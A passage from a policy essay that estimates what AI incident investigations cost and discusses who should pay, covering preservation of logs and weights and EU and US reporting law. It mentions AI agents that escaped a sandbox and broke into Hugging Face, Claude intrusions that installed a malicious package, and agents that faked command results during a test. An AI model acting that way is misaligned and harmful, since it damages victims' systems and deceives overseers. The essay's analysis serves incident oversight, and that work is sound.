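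A developer could now use a cheap model instead of a keyword search for the first stage. The model could read everything for $1.2 million and pass 2% of it to a better one, for about $1.7 million in total. It could look for any harmful behaviour, not just signs of internet access. This became realistic only recently. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the input price of an earlier Luna model from $1 to $0.20 (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*), which reduced the cost of reading 481 million transcripts from $24 million to $4.8 million. A cheap model would probably miss more than an expensive one, so the developer would still have to test it with planted cases.

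### Three worked estimates

All three estimates assume that staff cost $10,000 per person per week including overheads, outside lawyers cost $1,000 an hour, and a training chip costs $3 an hour. They use current list prices for models. A developer pays less than that to run its own models, but gives up capacity it could have sold.

Re-runs need one more calculation. Suppose a model acts with 200,000 tokens of context, and each turn adds 1,000 tokens of its own output and 1,000 tokens of tool results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens of stored context. Storing new text costs another $10 per million under the company's usual multiplier. Each turn then costs:

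(200,000 × $0.20 + 1,000 × $40 + 2,000 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.10

A ten-turn continuation costs $1, and a full run of 1,881 actions, the length of the Mythos 5 transcript, costs about $188. If the model had to reprocess the whole context on every turn at $8 per million tokens, each turn would cost about sixteen times as much. Even at $188 per run, the roughly 12,000 full runs needed to catch a behaviour that occurs in one of every 4,000 runs would cost about $2.3 million.

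In the **product bug** case, users complain that answers have got worse, as Claude users did in 2025. Five engineers work on the problem for three weeks. A model reads 200,000 conversations of 5,000 tokens each, at $1 per million tokens. The engineers also run 100,000 short test prompts through Sonnet 5.5 at the discounted rate, with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per prompt. Lawyers spend 20 hours on the public explanation.

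The estimate for a **multi-agent incident** assumes that three outside investigators and ten company staff work for four weeks. AI analysis costs $160,000, the upper figure for METR's work at current prices. Investigators restart agents from 20 points in the transcripts, create five versions of each point, and run 100 ten-turn continuations per version, for a total of 10,000 continuations. The estimate doubles the cost of these continuations to cover a model that simulates tool results and another that grades the runs. Lawyers spend 200 hours on agreements and redactions. The company keeps the logs, weights, transcripts and container disks for a year.

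**In an inquiry that retrains a model**, ten people work for twelve weeks. They use a model to read 9.2 million training episodes of 50,000 tokens each. The developer repeats the later part of reinforcement learning six times from a saved checkpoint, three with the suspect environments and three without. Each repeat uses 5,000 chips for ten days. The developer tests each of the six resulting models in 150 full runs. Simulation and grading again double the cost of these runs. Lawyers spend 300 hours. The developer had already kept a hundred full training checkpoints for a year.

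| Cost | Product bug | Multi-agent incident | Retraining inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Negligible | $8,000 | $336,000 |
| Staff time | $150,000 | $520,000 | $1,200,000 |
| AI analysis of logs | $1,000 | $160,000 | $460,000 |
| Re-runs | $700 | $20,000 | $340,000 |
| Retraining | None | None | $21,600,000 |
| Legal review and redaction | $20,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| **Total** | **About $172,000** | **About $908,000** | **About $24.2 million** |

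Labor accounts for most of the cost of the first two inquiries, so even large errors in the token prices would not change those totals much. Chips account for almost 90% of the cost of the third. Each training run costs $3.6 million on these assumptions, and a developer that needed half as many chips would save $10.8 million.

The number of suspected causes affects the cost even more. Testing ten groups of environments one at a time, with three runs for each group and three for comparison, would take 33 runs and cost about $119 million. A developer could experiment on a model a tenth of the size for roughly a tenth of the price, but the larger model might not behave the same way.

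Adding suspect data to a finished model is much cheaper than retraining the model without it. OpenAI lists a training price of $25 per million tokens for GPT-4.1, an older model, so training it on 100 million tokens of suspect examples would cost $2,500. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model also has to generate its own attempts, but it is still far cheaper than retraining. Developers will therefore usually find it easier to show that a kind of training *can* cause a behaviour than to show that it did.

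None of the totals includes delay. If an incident idles 10,000 chips, the developer loses $720,000 a day at the same chip price. Five idle days would cost $3.6 million, about four times the cost of the whole multi-agent inquiry. Some of this loss comes from containing the incident and would occur without any investigation. But the cost of delay gives a developer a strong reason to restart work before investigators have finished, and another reason to give them an isolated copy to study.

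### How this compares with breaches and air crashes

The multi-agent estimate of $908,000 is in line with what a large company might already spend investigating a serious data breach. NetDiligence, a cyber-risk company, studied insurance claims and found that crisis services cost smaller firms an average of $152,000 out of a total of $264,000 per incident, and large firms $3 million out of $10.3 million (Carrier Management, 2025). Crisis services usually include lawyers, customer notices and public relations as well as forensics, so the forensic work alone costs less.

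Investigation costs vary more widely in aviation. The NTSB's budget is about $140 million a year, and it handles well over a thousand aviation cases annually along with rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. Even if it spent the entire budget on aviation, the average case would cost less than $140,000. Most of these aviation cases involve small aircraft, and the figure leaves out the cost of staff whom manufacturers and airlines lend to investigations.

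An investigation can cost far more when evidence is missing. After Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in 2014, Australia, Malaysia and China spent about A$200 million searching the seabed and found neither the main wreckage nor the recorders. Keeping one full checkpoint costs $280 a month. If the developer deletes it, no search will recover it, and trying to recreate it by training again would cost millions at the prices above.

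### What AI analysis makes cheaper

AI has already made reading logs cheap, and re-runs are becoming cheaper too. Faster analysis may also reduce the damage from an ongoing attack. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* puts the average time to identify and contain a breach at 247 days, and reports that organisations using security AI extensively took 65 fewer days and saved $1.93 million. Those organisations may also have had better security in other ways, so AI probably doesn't account for all of the difference.

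Checking the AI's work is not getting cheaper at the same rate. Checking a thousand pages of METR's AI-written analysis against the transcripts would take a person about 167 hours at ten minutes a page, or roughly $42,000 of staff time. That is more than it cost to have a model read every transcript once. Cheaper AI reading also encourages investigators to ask more questions, which creates more pages to check. They can reduce the checking by reviewing a random sample of routine findings and fully checking only the findings that support their main conclusions.

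AI can draft a redaction request or suggest interview questions, but a company's lawyers and an outside investigator still have to agree on what to publish, and employees still have to be willing to talk. Retraining takes as many chips as before, even if an AI designs the experiment. As reading gets cheaper, these items will make up a growing share of the total cost.

### What preventing a repeat is worth

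An inquiry pays for itself if it reduces expected losses by more than it costs. If *p*₀ is the chance of a repeat without the inquiry, *p*₁ the chance with it, *L* the loss from a repeat and *C* the cost of the inquiry, the condition is:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

With a loss of $10.3 million, the average for large firms in the insurance study, the product-bug inquiry would have to reduce the chance of a repeat by only 1.7 percentage points, and the multi-agent inquiry by about 9 points. A smaller loss raises these thresholds. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the insurer Chubb's average cyber claim from US businesses with at least $1 billion in revenue was about $4.4 million in 2025, double the previous year's figure. At $4.4 million, the multi-agent inquiry would need a reduction of about 21 points.

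The retraining inquiry could not pay for itself by preventing one incident of either size. It also has to be compared with the next cheapest option. Suppose fixing every suspicious environment, without proving which one was responsible, lowers the chance of a repeat from 20% to 5%. Retraining can remove only the remaining five percentage points, so its $21.6 million in chip time would be worthwhile only if a repeat would cost more than $432 million. A developer might still choose it when the alternative is to abandon a model that was very expensive to train, or when the same cause could affect several later models.

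Average breach costs are also a poor guide to the worst AI incidents, because many copies of a model can fail in the same way at once, and a more capable successor with the same flaw can do more damage. The four Claude intrusions seem to have done limited damage, but a calculation based only on that damage would leave out most of the reason to investigate them.

The developer may not count all of these benefits. If it would bear only a fifth of a $10.3 million loss and victims would bear the rest, the multi-agent inquiry would have to reduce the chance of a repeat by 44 percentage points, rather than 9, to save the developer money. Competitors that train their models in similar ways could also benefit from the findings without paying for them.

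## Who should pay

At present, each party tends to pay for the investigation it wants. Developers fund inquiries into their own models, and donors fund outside investigators who charge no fee. Victims pay to find out what happened to their systems, and plaintiffs pay for their own experts. Nobody planned this arrangement, and it works badly when the party that needs an investigation can't afford one, or when nobody who can afford one wants it.

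### Who pays now

OpenAI has the largest known bill. In August 2026 its staff told a security conference that the company had used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that’s costing OpenAI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three infrastructure experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip. Forlini's own guess of about $7 million is several times the $908,000 estimated above for a multi-agent incident, probably because OpenAI was also searching the rest of its infrastructure for problems. OpenAI may have used chips already budgeted for research instead of spending extra money, but that would have delayed the research. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that OpenAI also worked with the security company CrowdStrike.

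Donors paid the wages of METR's investigators. METR gets most of its money from foundations and individuals, and a little from taxpayers through the UK's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a lot of free computing from AI companies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*.

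Free computing from the company under investigation can make up much of an inquiry's cost. If METR's three investigators worked on the OpenAI case for four weeks at $10,000 a week each, their time cost $120,000. OpenAI's credits were worth $400,000 at list prices, but would have cost the company about $120,000 to provide if it earned the 70% margin on computing that Forlini cites. Even at that lower figure, OpenAI would have supplied half the resources for an inquiry for which METR charged no fee.

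Hugging Face paid for its own investigation. It hired outside forensic specialists, ran an AI model on its own servers and had staff working around the clock, but its disclosure didn't include a total cost. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). He wanted the computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences, not to cover the company's expenses. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither request, and Delangue had not sued.

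Ticong's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* advises affected companies to record staff time and outside fees from the start, and to record service disruptions separately. This is sensible, but the records help only if someone else has to pay. The owners of the fifteen systems that installed Claude's malicious package also had reason to check for damage. Checking alone could be a serious expense for a small business.

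### A claimant who had to find the defendant's data

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the claimants paid experts to recover evidence that Tesla already had. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was looking for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Moments later, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of data that Tesla could turn into a video of what the car had detected.

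The claimants began asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers, found no snapshot and said it had never received one. In August 2024 the claimants obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them five years after the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the claimants found the snapshot within minutes, using a laptop and a copy of one unit's memory. The memory also contained confirmation that Tesla had received the data. Tesla had earlier suggested switching the unit on to see what it held, but the hacker objected because an automatic update might have destroyed the evidence.

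The claimants accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked the judge to decide the case, or at least its central issue, in their favour. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) rejected this request, finding that Tesla had been negligent but not that it had acted deliberately. It required Tesla to repay the legal and expert costs of obtaining and testing the snapshot and the video. Tesla had already offered to cover these costs and may have paid most of them before the order.

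The order came almost six years after the crash and did not cover the rest of the claimants' investigation. In the United States, lawyers often advance such costs in return for a share of any damages. This lets claimants bring a case over a death or a serious injury. Few lawyers would advance the same money for a small loss, and a near miss has no damages to share.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending and records that the Chamber filed a brief in July urging the court to throw out the verdict. In a separate Florida lawsuit over a death, a judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two orders to produce evidence, and made it pay the claimants' related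 legal and expert fees, Electrek reports.

The jury put most of the blame for the Key Largo crash on the driver. But the driver could have done nothing about the missing snapshot, and Tesla could have avoided the whole expense with a better search. The party most to blame for an accident may therefore not be the one responsible for the cost of explaining it.

The claimants were also lucky that the police had kept the hardware. The engineer Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), explains that a Tesla "phones home" with some of its data after a crash, so there were two places to look for it. Someone harmed by an AI agent that runs in its developer's data centre has only their own logs.

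### What a payment rule should achieve

A good rule would give companies a reason to prevent incidents and to keep the records that make investigations cheap. It would keep investigators independent of the people they investigate, and it would not discourage companies from reporting incidents. It would also be fair to small developers and to those that release open-weight models, who may earn little from a model and can't see how others use it.

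No single payer does well on all four:

| Who pays | Incentive to prevent harm | Independence | Willingness to disclose | Small and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, which picks the investigator | Strong | Weak | Weak | One inquiry could bankrupt them |
| Developer, but a regulator picks | Strong | Good | Weak | Same problem |
| Company using the model | Strong for its own setup, weak for training | Depends on who picks | Weak | Spares developers, burdens small users |
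| Industry levy | Weaker | Good if a public body spends it | Better | Fair if the smallest are exempt |
| Taxpayers | Weakest | Good if funding is secure | Better | Fair |
| Insurers | Good if premiums reflect risk | Mixed | Good towards the insurer, poor towards the public | Depends on affordable cover |
| Whoever the findings blame | Good in theory | Under pressure from all sides | Weak | They can't afford the dispute |

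### The case for charging the developer

The best argument for making developers pay comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. Suppose a badly configured test will cause $100,000 of damage. The developer could prevent it with a $5,000 check, while the victim would need $300,000 of extra security. The developer will run the check if it has to bear the loss. If the victim bears the loss instead, it will accept the damage, because prevention would cost it more.

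A court may not know any of these figures. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed asking only which party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. For a frontier model, that is usually the developer, which chooses the training, safeguards and tests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes a growing consensus among scholars that AI developers are the least-cost avoiders, with various caveats, but doesn't itself argue for that view.

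The argument applies even more clearly to the cost of the investigation, because a developer that expects to pay for it has more reason to keep good logs. OpenAI, for example, could have saved METR a lot of work by recording the time of each action.

The party that could have prevented an incident most cheaply isn't always the developer. In the Claude incidents, either Anthropic or its contractor Irregular could have discovered the open connection by trying to load a web page, but only Anthropic could have changed the model's tendency to carry on. A court's answer would depend on which cause it considered, though the victims would be a poor choice to bear the cost in either case.

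Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. A $2 million inquiry would be a trivial expense for OpenAI but could close a start-up. An open-weight developer may not know that a stranger has used its model in an attack. Investigators can study a published model without negotiating for access, which removes one of the larger expenses, but they may still need the training records.

The other objection is that the company paying for an inquiry can influence it, as OpenAI could when it negotiated METR's scope. To deal with this, several industries require the company to pay but let someone else decide what the investigator does.

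### Paying for an inquiry without controlling it

When thieves steal card details from a shop, Visa, Mastercard and the other card companies can require the shop to hire a forensic investigator from an approved list. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, keeps the list and sets the rules. The shop pays, but the investigator also reports to the card companies, so the shop can't hide a finding that it stored data it should have deleted.

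A company that has to pay for an official inquiry can still commission a second one in private. After thieves stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013, one team from Verizon investigated for the card companies and another helped Target's lawyers. In 2015 a federal judge allowed Target to keep most of the second team's work from the customers and banks suing it. AI developers could also keep their most candid analysis for their lawyers, so the official investigator would need direct access to the evidence.

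UK financial regulators have more control over outside reviews. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a firm to be reviewed by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The regulator sets the scope and either approves the firm's choice of expert or appoints one itself. The firm pays either way. An AI regulator with this power could have added the questions that OpenAI left out of METR's agreement.

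Such control does not guarantee publication. The Financial Conduct Authority commissioned a skilled person's report on how the bank RBS had treated struggling small businesses, but at first published only a summary. Parliament's Treasury Committee released the full report in February 2018. An AI law based on section 166 would need to specify what must be published.

Companies have also paid for part of a public investigation. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board, and the first searches failed to find the wreckage. Airbus and Air France then paid for further searches directed by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. The last search, which reportedly cost about $12.5 million, found the wreckage in April 2011. The French state paid to raise the recorders, which showed that the crew had lost control after ice blocked the airspeed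 sensors.

The companies had an interest in the result, but they were paying for a search, and a recorder contains the same data whoever pays to find it. Interpreting the data was more contentious. That summer a French pilots' union suspended its participation in the investigation because the BEA had dropped a draft recommendation about the aircraft's stall warning. The dispute shows how readily people suspect that a company's money has influenced an investigation, though it isn't evidence that Airbus's money influenced the BEA. In an AI inquiry, a developer could reasonably pay for data extraction and computing while someone else pays the people who interpret the results.

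US oil-spill law lets public officials investigate first and charge the company later. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the party responsible for a spill is liable for damage to natural resources, including the reasonable cost of assessing that damage. Officials acting as trustees for the public assess the damage. They must invite the responsible party to take part, but they make the final decisions. A trust fund, financed largely by a tax on oil, can pay when nobody has identified the responsible party or that party refuses to pay.

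This would suit Hugging Face's position well, because a victim could investigate immediately and then recover reasonable costs from the developer without first proving negligence. But the Act makes polluters pay for measuring the damage, which is a narrower task than explaining why a well blew out. For AI, the equivalent is finding out which systems an agent entered and what it took. The Act offers weaker support for charging a developer for months of research into its training methods.

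### Charging the company that used the model

A deployer is a company that uses a model in its own product or business. It often knows more than the developer about the immediate risks, because it decides which tools the agent can use and how closely people supervise it. If a deployer gives an agent permission to delete both its database and the backups, the developer is very unlikely to be the party that could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. The deployer also profits from replacing human checks with an agent.

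A deployer can investigate its own part of the system but not the model's training. If it had to pay for the whole investigation, it would be paying for answers that only the developer could supply, at whatever speed the developer chose. Small businesses would be worst off, since they can't negotiate the terms on which they use a frontier model.

It is fairer to make deployers pay for producing their own logs and settings, and for any extra work caused by failing to keep them. This wouldn't have helped in the two main cases of summer 2026, because the developers were running the models themselves.

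### Spreading the cost

An industry levy would collect money from many developers before anyone knew where the next incident would happen. Sharing the cost makes sense because competitors also benefit from the findings. A public body could then choose and pay the investigator, who would not depend on any one company for future work.

The levy could be small. Ten outside inquiries a year at $2 million each would cost $20 million, or 0.02% of revenue for an industry earning $100 billion. Basing the levy on revenue and exempting small firms would protect start-ups and most open-weight developers, though a large company that gives its model away should still contribute.

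Economists would object that a levy weakens the incentive to be careful, since careful companies help pay for careless ones. The size of this effect depends on what else the company stands to lose. Suppose an incident costs a developer $10.3 million, the average breach loss for large firms mentioned earlier, and the inquiry costs another $2 million. If the developer pays for the whole inquiry, preventing the incident saves it $12.3 million. If a levy funds the inquiry and the developer contributes 30% of the levy, its share is $600,000 and prevention saves it $10.9 million, which weakens the incentive by only about 11%.

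After a near miss with no other losses, the incentive would fall by 70%, from $2 million to $600,000. But near misses are the easiest incidents for a company to hide, so a large bill might discourage reporting more than it encourages care. Regulators can restore the incentive by fining dangerous conduct, without raising the price of an investigation.

Taxpayers already pay for air accident investigations in the United States. Congress funds the NTSB through annual appropriations, and federal law also gives it a $2 million emergency fund for investigations. Its annual budget is about 40 cents per US resident. The NTSB doesn't bill airlines for its investigations, so the cost of the official inquiry gives them no reason to delay reporting a crash. Aviation companies that join an investigation as parties still pay their own experts.

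The case for public funding is that the public gets the findings, and that investigators who rely on the companies may produce less useful ones. The obvious objection is that the public would be paying for the mistakes of some of the world's richest companies. Public funding can also be interrupted, as it was when the NTSB had to send most of its staff home during the federal shutdown of 2018–19. A levy paid directly into a dedicated fund is harder to interrupt, although legislators can still change the law behind it.

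### Leaving it to insurers

Insurers already pay for forensic work after many data breaches. They see claims from many companies, can charge careless ones more, and can refuse cover to an AI developer that doesn't keep logs. A small developer could replace an unpredictable bill with a regular premium. Policies also usually require prompt notice of an incident, so a company that hides one risks losing its cover.

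*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes several existing policies that might cover a developer. Professional liability insurance for technology companies might cover losses caused by a negligently built agent, and general liability insurance might cover injuries caused by an agent in a physical product. However, since January 2026, US insurers have had standard policy wording available if they want to exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

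Even a willing insurer may not want to find the root cause. It needs to know whether the policy covers the loss and whether someone else should reimburse it, and it can often answer both questions without studying the model's training. It also has little reason to publish its findings, since its knowledge of past claims helps it set prices and they could help people sue its customer.

A law could require insured developers to give incident findings to a public body. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also mentions its author's proposal to make developers strictly and solely liable, up to a limit, for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents. Victims then wouldn't have to prove negligence or work out whom to sue, and one insurer would know from the start that the claim was its own. The proposal would do little for the smaller incidents that make up most of the record so far.

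### Making the findings decide

It seems fairest to wait for the inquiry's results and charge whoever caused the incident. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that, in discrimination cases over certain automated decisions, Colorado's 2026 law assigns developers and deployers shares of the fault. The cost of an inquiry could be split by the same percentages. A developer whose model worked properly would then pay nothing toward investigating an incident caused by a deployer's reckless setup.

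But every finding would then affect how much someone owes. The Next Web points out that what OpenAI owes Hugging Face looks different depending on whether the agents escaped on their own or an engineer misconfigured a sandbox. Both descriptions are partly true, and each side would have a financial reason to stress the one that suited it. Company experts assisting the investigator would have the same reason. Small firms would also run out of money for lawyers first.

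Fault thresholds make this worse because people investigating AI incidents can rarely measure a cause's contribution to within one percentage point. Under some US negligence rules, a claimant who is 50% at fault recovers nothing, while one who is 49% at fault recovers about half. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* calls such jumps liability cliffs and uses two of its scenarios to test whether mock jurors would adjust the fault percentages they assigned to avoid them.

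Paying the investigator according to the result would be no better, because an investigator who earned a fee only for finding a root cause would be tempted to announce one on weak evidence. Malaysia agreed to pay by result in 2018, when it offered Ocean Infinity up to $70 million only if it found the missing flight MH370. The company did not find the plane and was not paid. That arrangement worked because anyone can recognise a wreck, whereas a root cause is harder to confirm.

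A narrower version avoids most of these problems. The investigator could charge a party for extra work the party caused, such as by losing logs or ignoring a request. The court in *Benavides* did this without deciding who had caused the crash. It only had to decide whether Tesla should have found the data sooner and what the delay had cost.

### When hiding an incident is cheaper

Charging a developer for an inquiry makes honesty expensive. Suppose the inquiry costs *C*, a company that conceals an incident has a probability *q* of discovery, and on discovery it must pay for the inquiry plus a penalty *P*. If it discloses, it pays *C*. If it hides the incident, it expects to pay *q*(*C* + *P*). Hiding is cheaper whenever:

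*P* < *C* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

Suppose an inquiry costs $2 million and an incident the company hides has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered. If it is discovered, the company pays for the inquiry plus a penalty. Hiding the incident is cheaper on average than disclosing it if the penalty is below $18 million. At $18 million, the expected cost of hiding is 0.1 × ($2 million + $18 million) = $2 million, the same as the cost of disclosure.

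The inquiry is rarely the only cost of disclosure. A company may also lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw a model. If these cost $20 million whenever the incident becomes public, the necessary penalty is much higher:

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if disclosure costs only the $2 million inquiry | Penalty needed with $20 million of other costs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 million | $22 million |
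| 30% | $4.7 million | $51 million |
| 10% | $18 million | $198 million |
| 1% | $198 million | $2.2 billion |

Making the inquiry free for companies that report promptly solves the problem only when the inquiry is the main cost. With the other $20 million included and a 10% chance of discovery, a free inquiry reduces the necessary penalty from $198 million to $178 million. Raising the chance of discovery to 30% instead reduces it to $51 million. So a government that wants more disclosure should probably improve detection first, for example by protecting whistleblowers and requiring logs that an inspector can check.

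Incidents inside a developer's own tests are the hardest to detect, because no customers are there to report them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If Anthropic had not disclosed its intrusions, the public might never have learned of them.

Discovery of a cover-up can do a company far more damage than the original incident, which adds a penalty beyond the expected costs in the calculation. Forlini reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its reputation for trustworthiness was worth a lot of money. That may be enough to keep a famous company honest, but a little-known developer with no share sale ahead has less to lose.

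Companies can also avoid the choice between reporting and concealing an incident by not looking for one. Anthropic found its incidents by searching test runs, which nobody had required it to do. If each incident had come with a $2 million bill, it would have had a reason to search fewer runs. A penalty for concealment doesn't apply to a company that never found the incident, so a regulator would also have to penalise companies that don't make reasonable searches. A company that searched thoroughly and found an incident should not have to pay more than one that didn't search.

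### Different payers for different parts

These problems are easier to manage if the costs are shared. The developer should pay to preserve its evidence, carry out its own first inquiry and extract data for outsiders, because it can do all three most cheaply and can reduce the cost by preparing. If its agents break into someone else's systems, it should also promptly repay the victim's reasonable forensic costs, whether or not anyone has proved negligence. Victims would need a simple way to claim, since a small business can't spend years in court over a $20,000 bill.

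Large developers should fund outside investigators through a levy, and a public body should choose the investigators and set the scope of their work. Taxpayers could pay for that body's permanent staff, so that it doesn't depend entirely on the industry it investigates. A company that reported an incident promptly would pay nothing beyond the levy for the outside inquiry, but one that hid the incident or carelessly lost evidence would reimburse the levy fund for the added work, on top of any penalty.

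After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would still have paid for its own 3 million GPU hours, and Hugging Face could have billed OpenAI for its specialists and staff time. The fund would have paid for METR's wages and the computing, and METR could have asked about training without OpenAI's agreement.

The levy can't easily cover retraining experiments, because it raises $20 million a year and a single experiment would cost an estimated $24 million. The fund shouldn't pay for one merely because an investigator is curious. But if a developer wants to bring back a withdrawn model because it says it has found and removed the cause, the developer should pay for the experiment that proves this.

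The fund would also have to cover cases where nobody else can pay, as the oil-spill fund does. An attacker in a country whose courts won't cooperate might run an open-weight model trained by a small company that has since closed. The victim would still need to know what happened, and other companies using the same weights would need to know whether their systems could do the same thing.

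## What the law already requires developers to keep

A public fund could pay for an investigation, but the investigators would still depend on what the developer had kept. As of early December 2026, the main laws on advanced AI require developers to report some incidents and keep some documents, but they mostly don't require them to keep the logs, weights and checkpoints that could explain an incident. In the United States, the strongest protection for that evidence is a much older rule that anyone who expects a lawsuit must keep the evidence relevant to it.

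### Reporting an incident without keeping the evidence

The incident-reporting rule in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires only a short report. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The rule does not require the developer to keep its logs after filing the report.

The deadlines for a first report vary widely. Sidhu and colleagues set out those in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53:

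| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious incidents |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Similar, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
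| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would begin when the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI would probably have reached that point at least a week after the trouble began, and by then container resets had erased part of the record.

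Many incidents would not trigger SB 53's reporting deadline. The law counts the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is physically injured. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce the deception and materially increases catastrophic risk.

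Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face attack or the Claude intrusions. The deception category might cover OpenAI's agents, because some of them faked the results of their commands during a test of their hacking, not their honesty. But a regulator would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

### Logs of high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act contains the clearest duty to keep logs, but that duty does not apply yet. The duty covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial changes and monitor how the systems perform in use.

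For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act requires the log to include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. It doesn't specify what other systems' logs must contain, so a company could argue that a hiring agent's log was adequate even if it omitted the model's reasoning or the exact text the model had received.

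Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Article 18 also requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. National authorities can demand both. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

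The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs can be too short. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, when a company that had deleted its logs after six months might have had nothing left to examine.

#### Investigating without changing the system

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". This is the closest the Act comes to protecting the model itself as evidence.

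This protection is narrow, though. Once the provider has told the authorities, it can make the change, and the article doesn't require it to save a copy first. The article also covers only changes made as part of an investigation, so a provider that replaces a faulty model to protect its customers could describe this as corrective action, which the same article requires.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. Article 73 depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it will have little practical effect until those rules apply.

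Even once these rules apply, they would probably not cover incidents like those of summer 2026. A general-purpose agent in a hacking test is not a high-risk system merely because it is dangerous. The Act also largely excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market.

### General-purpose models and the EU code

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most capable models to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

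LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of this duty is uncertain because it depends on a single definition, that of a "serious incident". The Act defines the term by the harm an AI system directly or indirectly leads to, such as a death, serious property damage or a breach of fundamental rights. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this, and recommends reading the duty more broadly and improving incentives to report voluntarily.

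A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Its chapter on safety and security requires more than SB 53 does. An incident report should include the chain of events, the model involved and a root-cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

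Signatories keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years, and descriptions of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its release. But investigators can't rerun a model from the middle of a transcript with only a description of it. A developer could delete the checkpoint that caused the incident after a month, even if it keeps the incident records for five years.

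The Commission can also demand documents from the provider and, under Article 92, request access to the model, including through its source code, to evaluate it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These investigative powers are useful while the relevant version still exists, but they don't create a general duty to keep old versions in case the Commission asks for them.

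### What a European victim can demand

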